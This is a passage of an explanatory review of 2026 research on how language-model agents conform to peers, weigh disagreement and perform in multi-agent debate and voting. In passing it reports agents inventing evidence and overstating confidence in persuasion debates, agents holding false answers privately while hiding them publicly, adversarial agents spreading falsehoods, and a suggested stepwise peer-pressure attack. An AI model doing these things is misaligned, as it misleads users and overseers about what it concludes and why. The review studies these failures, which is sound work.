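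In the hidden condition, Ni and Zou replaced the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)" and changed nothing else. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. Ni and Zou conclude that seeing its earlier answer had anchored the model. This makes sense for a system that continues text, because an agent that has already said "Madrid" in a transcript is likely to say it again. But the earlier answer adds little evidence, since the model had worked it out from the question alone and could do so again. Even counted as a separate opinion, it is only one against three, which can't justify a difference of 81 points.

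A similar effect appears in a larger model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measures a peer's influence on a scale from 0, where the peer has no effect, to 1, where the other model always changes its answer. Llama-3.3-70B's influence on Qwen2.5-72B was 0.13 when Qwen could see its own first answer and 0.76 when that answer was removed. Some of what looks like steadfastness is therefore just repetition, though not in every model. Removing Llama-3.3-70B's own first answer did not change Qwen's influence on it, and Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often when Ni and Zou hid its answer.

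The trace shows that a model computed the original fact, but not that the model accepted or relied on it, so Ni and Zou don't call it a belief. To test whether the fact could still affect the answer, they artificially strengthened it inside models that had given in. This made the original answer the most likely one in up to 41% of trials for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, a less certain difference, and the other two models showed no effect.

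The absence of a trace doesn't show that a model was persuaded. In another test, a coordinator ordered the models to state a particular falsehood regardless of what they believed. The trace of the original fact fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the others, even though the order gave them no reason to change their beliefs. Ni and Zou could test only facts that a model reliably got right, which were 3% to 9% of their collection.

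### What models answer in private

Researchers can also compare a model's public and private answers by questioning it where its peers can't see. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the copies kept arguing for a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate exchange.

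Without an adversary, only 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer in private. This rose to 44.8% with one adversary and 60.5% with three. The agents often didn't reveal this in the public discussion. With three adversaries, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. One agent had already privately named Orchies as the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam, but in the discussion it said only that the others' confidence in Orchies was interesting.

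In *Silent Dissent*, models gave the wrong answer in public but still computed the fact behind the right one. In Huang and colleagues' study, models gave a wrong answer in private but withheld it in public. These results are compatible, because a model could give a false answer in private and still compute the fact behind the true one. The studies also applied different kinds of pressure, since Ni and Zou's peers were a unanimous majority and Huang and colleagues' adversaries were a persistent minority. Psychologists have found a similar contrast in people, who tend to agree with majorities in public without changing their minds, but tend to be influenced by minorities more in private than in public.

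In the private question, the researchers asked the agent to draw on both its own knowledge and the discussion, so it might only have been summarising what it had read. The agent still gave false answers when asked for its own view, which makes a real change of answer more likely. But what a model says is only indirect evidence of what, if anything, it believes.

### How much of the effect needs a peer

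A wrong answer from a peer might change a model's answer because of the peer or simply because the model has read the answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by repeating a wrong answer six times with no speaker at all. They tested six open-weight models on seven sets of questions:

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers it abandoned |
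|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the answer had no speaker, and attributing the answer to numbered people slightly reduced the effect. The 57.4% figure alone would suggest strong social pressure, even though the people added nothing. The models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers when the text named an option that didn't exist, so they weren't just reacting to any text that looked like an answer.

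A sentence with no named speaker can still be testimony, since somebody presumably put it there for a reason. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat repeated statements as evidence. If so, the six models they tested gave a great deal of weight to evidence from an unknown source. All six were small by 2026 standards, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Ni and Zou had no control without a named speaker, and they acknowledge that some of the apparent conformity may occur without one.

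### Whether the peer's reliability matters

The models Hu and Qu tested changed their answers more often when experts contradicted them than when ordinary people did, as they should. But they also changed 67.7% of their correct answers when the prompt included a wrong answer in what it described as a corrupted log, more than when six people gave the same wrong answer. In a separate test, two of the models still changed 52% of their correct answers when the prompt presented a wrong answer as an unrelated random string.

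Models also respond to facts about their peers that have nothing to do with reliability, such as meaningless group labels. Soffer and colleagues told 12 open-weight models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and showed them wrong answers from seven peers. Without any groups, the models gave in 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when all the peers were in Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were all in Group Green. People showed the same bias more strongly in a 1990 experiment by the social psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues. Subjects agreed with an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

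When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. The models then gave in to their own group 8.0% of the time and to the other group 4.8%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that a speaker can gain influence by sharing even an attribute such as shirt colour with an influential speaker.

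A model should also give more weight to peers on subjects it knows less about. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found this pattern in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Across the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge test, the models gave in much less often on subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92). When four peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on that test, 54.8% on a hard science test and 71.0% on a test of obscure facts.

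Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo found that four peers reversed 14.7% of the general-knowledge answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, compared with 73.4% of the rest. So these models changed their answers mostly where those answers were weak, which is some of the best evidence that their revisions are partly reasonable.

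Laustsen and colleagues paired up seven open-weight models, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters, and found that neither certainty nor size reliably predicted which model would persuade the other. Small models often influenced larger ones from the same family as much as the larger ones influenced them. The models that were most consistent when they answered alone were often the easiest to persuade. Gemma-3-27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked ten times whether a sentence was sarcastic, yet it was the most easily influenced of the seven.

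However, a model can be consistent without being reliable. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that the sarcasm task gave the models so little to go on that most of them fell back on a fixed bias. Gemma called over 90% of the sentences sarcastic every time, although only about half were. A model like that should be easy to persuade, however consistent its answers are. The result about size also reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because they saw only a peer's answer and explanation, which needn't reveal how large the peer is. The findings do show that you can't predict how a model will respond to a peer by testing it alone. How far an answer moved depended more on which model received the message than on which one sent it.

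### Whether reasons matter

Laustsen and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a peer's explanation. They had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B disagree about whether sentences were sarcastic, then swapped their answers and explanations, so that each model saw its own earlier reasoning presented as the peer's and the peer's presented as its own.

| | Normal roles | Swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
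| How far Llama moved towards the answer labelled as its peer's | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| How far GPT-OSS moved towards the answer labelled as its peer's | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's reasoning than to Llama's, whoever it seemed to come from. This fits Kelly's view that the quality of the reasoning matters more than whose it is. But the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-OSS reasoned better or its explanations were only more persuasive.

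In Hussain and Nielbo's general-knowledge test, a one-line reason made little difference. Agents abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers when peers just stated a wrong one, 24.9% when peers added a reason, and only 18.6% when peers expressed great certainty. It seems sensible not to be swayed by mere confidence, although a conciliationist would treat it as evidence if confident peers had been right more often in the past.

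Ni and Zou's results suggest that models can reject some bad arguments. In one version, the peers named the right intermediate fact but drew the wrong conclusion, as if they had said that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain and that its capital is Rome. The two Qwen models and Llama gave in to this no more than 8% of the time. By comparison, Llama gave in 90% of the time to a wrong answer with no argument, and 97% of the time when the peers got the intermediate fact wrong but reasoned consistently from it. Gemma gave in to the inconsistent argument 24% of the time, about as often as to a wrong answer with no argument. Another explanation is that the peers helped the models by stating the right intermediate fact.

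### Counting the same opinion again

Repeating an answer adds little evidence, whereas independent agreement adds a lot. Hu and Qu compared repeated answers with answers from several speakers on two of their models:

| Wrong answers | One answer repeated, no speaker | Each from a different named speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% abandoned | 51.3% abandoned |
| 6 | 74.7% abandoned | 62.7% abandoned |

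Additional speakers had some effect and repetition alone became less persuasive, which are both improvements. But a single unattributed sentence still persuaded the models far more often than six separate speakers did. Nothing in the prompts showed that the six had worked independently, so the models had no reason to give them the full weight of six opinions, but it's harder to justify giving them less weight than one unattributed sentence.

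Repetition may also help explain what happened in Huang and colleagues' discussions. Once some ordinary agents had adopted the false answer, they helped spread it, so an agent might hear the adversary's claim from several apparently independent sources. Treating such sources as independent is the mistake that made robots A and B overconfident. When Huang and colleagues paired one ordinary agent with one adversary, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In the group of ten, where the adversary wrote only a tenth of the messages, ordinary agents did so 39.3% of the time on the same questions, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

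De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of up to 1,000 agents, and *Science Advances* published the work in 2026. The agents had to choose between two arbitrary options, neither of which was right. They started with random choices. At each step, the program showed one agent what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. For nearly every model tested, the probability of choosing option A closely followed this formula:

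P = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here *m* is the share of the group that favours A minus the share that favours B, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour A, so *m* is 0.2. An agent then chooses A 60% of the time if β is 1, 69% if β is 2 and 80% if β is 3.5. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random.

The formula implies that the odds of choosing A are *e* to the power of 2β*m*, so they depend on A's lead as a proportion of the group. If the judges are equally reliable and independent, however, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin in votes, so a vote of 300 to 200 is far stronger evidence than a vote of 30 to 20. The formula gives the same odds for both votes if β is the same. In fact β tended to be lower in larger groups, which makes the larger vote less persuasive than the smaller one.

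The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment tended to follow the majority, which wasn't a mistake because there was no truth to find. It would be a mistake if they responded in the same way to factual questions put to independent judges. The tendency was strong enough for groups of about 30 agents to agree when they ran on Llama 3 70B, about 80 with GPT-4o and about 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, all older models. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* quotes De Marzo on later work in which conformity alone led groups of individually well-behaved agents into stable states that conflicted with human values.

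### Open-mindedness and accuracy

Hussain and Nielbo tested an obvious remedy for models that give in too easily, which is to tell them to stand firm. They measured both "resistance", how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and "receptivity", how often it accepted a correct answer from its peers after getting a question wrong.

All five of the prompts Hussain and Nielbo tried that still required an immediate answer raised resistance but lowered receptivity. On the general-knowledge test, the Reflection prompt from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another prompt to avoid this trade-off, asking the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. These prompts made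 the models more stubborn without making them better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

Telling models to be open-minded has the opposite effect. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave models a "belief box", a list of written beliefs in the prompt, each with a strength from 1 to 5. They pictured revision like this:

new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument

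Researchers tested Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini on 46 disputes about professional ethics. They told each model how open-minded to be, showed it an argument against one of its listed beliefs and asked whether it had changed its mind. Models told to be more open-minded changed their minds more often, whether they started on the side that had won the original argument or the side that had lost. Models were also more likely to change their minds when outnumbered by their peers, and how much more likely depended on the size of the group.

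The belief-box experiment shows that a prompt can control how much a model revises. It doesn't show that the model believes what is in the box, and it gives no reason to think that open-minded models revise in the right cases. In the formula, open-mindedness increases the effect of every argument, good or bad. A fixed rule of moving halfway towards every peer has a similar flaw, because it applies no matter who made the mistake.

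Hussain and Nielbo improved both measures by asking the models to work through each question step by step before answering, with the peers' answers still in view. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where you can derive the answer, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in subjects that mainly test memory. The two measures did not both improve on the hard science test, where the models seldom completed a correct derivation.

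When a model derives the answer, it gets evidence that doesn't come from its peers, much as you and your friend would by checking the restaurant bill with a calculator. Telling the model to be firm or flexible gives it no evidence about the answer.

### Tests on stronger models

Few of these experiments used the most capable models of 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. To find which words each model used most often, they asked it 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one describing a plain-looking soup as surprisingly ___. They then had it choose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it used less often.

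When other participants chose a word that the model had sometimes produced itself, the model chose that word more often, by 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never produced, the average increase was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite word, 24 if it was less close, and 0 if it was far.

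These models therefore treated a far-fetched answer much as you would treat a friend's claim that your share of the bill is $450. Their response to plausible answers is harder to criticise, because two words can fit the same blank. A model that switches between them hasn't abandoned a correct answer, unlike one that switches from Madrid to Rome. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten barely changed the models' responses. Giving the extra participants so little weight would be reasonable if the participants shared their errors, but not if they had chosen independently, and the models had no information about which was true.

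Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could exploit this pattern by leading a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few peers. They didn't test this. If it works, the models' resistance to far-fetched answers would protect them only against peers who state such an answer outright.

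## Whether discussion among language-model agents improves their answers

In most conformity experiments, the researchers write the peers' answers themselves and make them wrong. In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, so a peer may be right and may give a good reason. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed a procedure that many later studies adapted:

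1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes the most common final answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT counted 225 gems and another counted 595. After reading the second copy's work, the first corrected the number of rubies to 140 but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. In the next round it reached the correct total of 595.

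With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, debate did better than a single agent and better than a simple vote:

| | One agent | Vote of three, no discussion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67% | 69% | 82% |
| Grade-school maths | 77% | 81% | 85% |

Discussion's four-point advantage over voting in grade-school maths is about as large as the margin of error, but the arithmetic result is stronger. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

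### Discussion compared with a vote

Later tests were less favourable. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They tried nine forms of debate, varying which answers each copy was shown and the number of rounds.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
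|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting without discussion would have achieved most of debate's improvement over a single agent. In arithmetic, discussion made the answers much less accurate. Five copies of Qwen were right 99% of the time when they just voted, but 76% after two rounds in which each copy read all the answers, and 67% after three. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tasks, such as common-sense questions (86% against 83%). With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best forms of debate did about equally well on the two tasks tested.

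Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that discussion doesn't change it on average. Suppose each of five agents' beliefs is a bag of marbles, three red for the right answer and two blue for a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a marble at random and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then looks at all five answers, including its own, and adds a marble of the matching colour for each. On average three of the five answers are right, which brings the bag to six red marbles out of ten, still 60%. A particular discussion can raise or lower that chance. If four answers are right, the agents move to 70%, and if only two are, they move to 50%.

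Discussion can make the majority vote less accurate even when it doesn't make the average agent less accurate. Before the discussion, a majority of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, this falls to 66.7%, because the agents all have the same marbles and so are more likely to be wrong together.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Each agent's sources must also be, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. If reading a peer's reasoning helps an agent notice a mistake, as in the treasure-chest example, right answers will spread more easily than wrong ones and average accuracy will rise. As evidence that real discussions resemble the model, Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat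 from round to round.

They also tried to make discussion favor correct answers. When they prevented agents from changing correct answers, accuracy in formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this requires an answer key. Two methods that don't require one were to let agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or to make them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still just below the 76.9% it got from voting without discussion.

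### Groups of unequal models

You might expect a mixed group to do better, because a strong model could correct a weak one. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which was the weakest of the three. These figures show how often the majority was right before and after two rounds of discussion:

| Group of three | Common sense | General knowledge | Grade-school maths |
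|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58% → 50% | 52% → 44% | 83% → 76% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 75% → 72% | 83% → 81% | 93% → 93% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66% → 64% | 65% → 68% | 88% → 93% |
| One of each | 67% → 65% | 58% → 63% | 87% → 90% |

Ten groups of agents each did three tasks, and discussion improved only 9 of the 30 results. It lowered every group's accuracy on common sense. Two Llama agents did worse after talking to a Mistral agent, even though they outnumbered it. Even a group that improved could do worse than a single model. The group with one of each model rose to 63% on general knowledge, but GPT-4o-mini scored 83% on those questions by itself.

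These are small, old models by the standards of 2026. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, and found very different behaviour. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet they ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

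You can't tell whether a discussion is changing agents' answers from how warmly they agree or how sharply they argue. The study's questions had no correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the agents were right to hold firm. It also doesn't show that newer models would be equally firm about arithmetic, where a peer can point to a definite mistake.

### When agents know different things

In most of these tests, every agent had the same information, but discussion can help more when agents know different things. Suppose three agents are choosing between two job candidates. They all know the same two points in favour of Adams, and each also knows a different point in favour of Baker. If all the points are equally important, each agent counts two for Adams and one for Baker. All three therefore vote for Adams, and no way of counting those votes can show that Baker is better. If they pool what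 they know, they count three points for Baker and two for Adams. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on tasks in which agents hold private clues, and found that discussion often produced better answers than the initial vote. The gains were large on HiddenBench, an existing set of hidden-profile problems where each private clue rules out an option, but small on a set of medical cases where most private clues were neutral.

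Different models may also notice different things in the same text. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. If someone could always side with whichever model was right, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. The researchers compared three ways of trying to realise this potential:

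- When they assigned the models opposite sides and told them to persuade a judge, the models invented evidence and overstated their confidence. On four of the six pairs, the group scored 14 to 45 points below its better member.
- When they told the models to reach a consensus, the models tended to repeat each other's arguments, and the group scored close to the average of the two.
- When they told the models to supply evidence the other had missed, and checked every quotation against the source, the group did better than its stronger member on average, though not with every pair.

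The collaborative version also did better than asking one model repeatedly and taking a vote, using the same amount of computing. This is good evidence that the instructions matter and that the poor results of ordinary debate don't apply to every kind of discussion. But detecting errors suits this method unusually well, because one model can point to a sentence and the judge can look it up.

### Are copies of one model peers?

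Copies of a model with the same instructions are perfect epistemic peers in Elga's sense, since you expect each to be right equally often when they disagree. That determines how to treat their disagreements, but how strongly their agreement supports an answer depends on whether they make different mistakes. Other copies will probably outvote one that gets a sum wrong through a random slip, but if training has left the model with a misconception, the copies will agree on the wrong answer.

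In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across answers from six different models with similar accuracy. As a rough guide, three answers from one model are worth 1.2 independent answers under the correlation formula, and three from different models are worth 1.6. Combining three answers from different models was, on average, 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

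Different models are therefore more useful peers than copies of the same model, but they are still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

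Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models made such similar errors that their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 questions, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people gave, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models interpreted an ambiguous sentence differently from most people.

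That explanation is less plausible for questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### The questions that every model gets wrong

If every model gives a wrong answer, you can't find the right one by voting or by choosing which model to trust. Chen therefore measured how often this happened among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tests used only some of the models.

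| Questions | Models | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | not all 67 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

In mathematics, the best of the 67 language models was right 83.6% of the time. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have raised this to 94.8%, since all 67 failed on the other 5.2% of the problems. This limit can't be worked out from the average correlation between pairs of models. A standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

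The science results show that multiple-choice questions can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would get a question wrong is about one in three million, so a ceiling near 100% doesn't show that any of them knows the answers. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

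The ceiling applies only to methods that pick one of the answers the models have already given. Discussion could in principle exceed it, as in the debates where Du and colleagues' agents all started out wrong but reached the right answer. Discussion could also end far below the ceiling, because a group that contains the right answer still has to recognise it. Across 455 groups of three models, Chen found that on hard questions a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member.

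Choosing models from different companies helps less than you might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens at a rate of:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using simple classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced shared false answers from 9.8%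 to 8.9% with one type of classifier and increased them slightly with another.

### Voting first and keeping dissent visible

The simplest way to preserve independence is to record every agent's answer before any of them sees another's. A program can then count each opinion once, whatever the agents say later. Choi and colleagues' results in effect test this method, and on average the first vote was more accurate than the answers after discussion. The method also takes little computation, since each agent answers only once. In a hidden profile, however, the first vote can be unanimous and wrong.

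When a group does need to talk, it matters whether dissenters speak up. Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer privately as well as in the discussion, and estimated three rates:

- *c*, how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway
- *a*, how often an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private
- γ, how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than away from it

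In their mathematical model, a small minority with the right answer grows only if *c*, the share of the time that dissenters hide their view, is below γ ÷ (γ + *a*). If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. When dissenters hide their view 30% of the time, correction (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) outweighs conversion to the majority (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), so the minority grows. When they hide it 80% of the time, correction falls to 0.12 and conversion rises to 0.40, so the minority disappears.

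Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide their dissent less often, and groups gained more from discussion. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. In a further test on four models, forcing all dissenters to state the majority's answer publicly removed nearly all the gain, but forcing them to state their own answers increased it only for GPT-4o-mini. Agents using the other three models already said much the same in public as in private.

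Visible dissent is therefore useful only if agents respond to it well. Groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because the agents then privately adopted the majority's answer less often. Reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. The mathematical model tracks only answers, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. The extra recoveries came when agents shared hidden clues, which suggests that agents should be asked for their evidence as well as their answers.

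### Rules for revising an answer

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which a program stores each agent's official answer and a list, fixed in advance, of the kinds of evidence that permit a change, such as a calculator's output or a passage from an approved source. If a message contains no evidence that the program can validate, the official answer stays the same, however many peers disagree. When the program allows a change, it records the evidence for it.

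In philosophical terms, the contract is a steadfast rule about bare disagreement. It gives no weight to a peer's opinion, only to first-order evidence. In a test on 3,000 questions, GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time alone and 69.8% after it saw peers' answers and reflected on them. No validated evidence was available, so the contract blocked all 697 changes of answer. This prevented 327 harmful changes but also 249 beneficial ones. Because every original answer was kept, accuracy returned to 72.4%.

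Alqithami then tested a version that admitted evidence, using Qwen2.5-7B and 200 scientific claims:

| What could affect the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49.0% |
| Retrieved passages | 61.5% |
| Retrieved passages and a persuasive majority | 33.5% |
| Evidence admitted under the contract | 53.0% |

The contract protected the model well against the majority, but its improvement over the model's unaided answers could easily be due to chance. The model did even better when it read the passages with no peers present. One reason may be that the program relied on a second, imperfect model to judge whether a passage supported a claim.

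Requiring more evidence doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In a simulation with five pieces of evidence, each mislabelled 20% of the time, agents ended up right 91.5% of the time if the labelling errors were independent and 84.0% if one error affected all five. When agents could revise their answers only if all five labels agreed, accuracy with independent errors fell to 51.1% because they could seldom revise. With shared errors it stayed at 84.0%, because the five labels agreed even when they were wrong.

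### Asking a human

Instead of trying to end a disagreement, a system can use it to decide when to ask a person. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose this for decisions that depend on values, such as whether to remove a hostile post. Their system compares the agents' reasons as well as their conclusions:

| | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
|---|---|---|
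| Similar reasons | Accept it | Ask a human |
| Different reasons | Accept it and keep the explanations | Look for more context |

Agents who describe a post in the same way but disagree about whether to remove it probably weigh free expression and harm differently, and more facts wouldn't settle that disagreement. If they describe the post differently, they may have misunderstood it.

Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of one model different moderation priorities and checked whether these categories matched human disagreement on 600 posts. People disagreed most about posts in the "ask a human" category, but only slightly more than about those in the "look for more context" category (0.78 against 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). Flagging posts by category caught 85% of the posts that divided people most, but only 40% of the flagged posts were of this kind, compared with 33% for random flagging.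 The researchers haven't tested whether sending cases to humans under these rules leads to better decisions.

A system that asks for help only when its agents disagree will also miss the errors they share, such as the 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's panel. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no answer key. You ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In different tests, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models affirmed. It can't expose the rest because the models' answers are consistent, as when both answer that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller.
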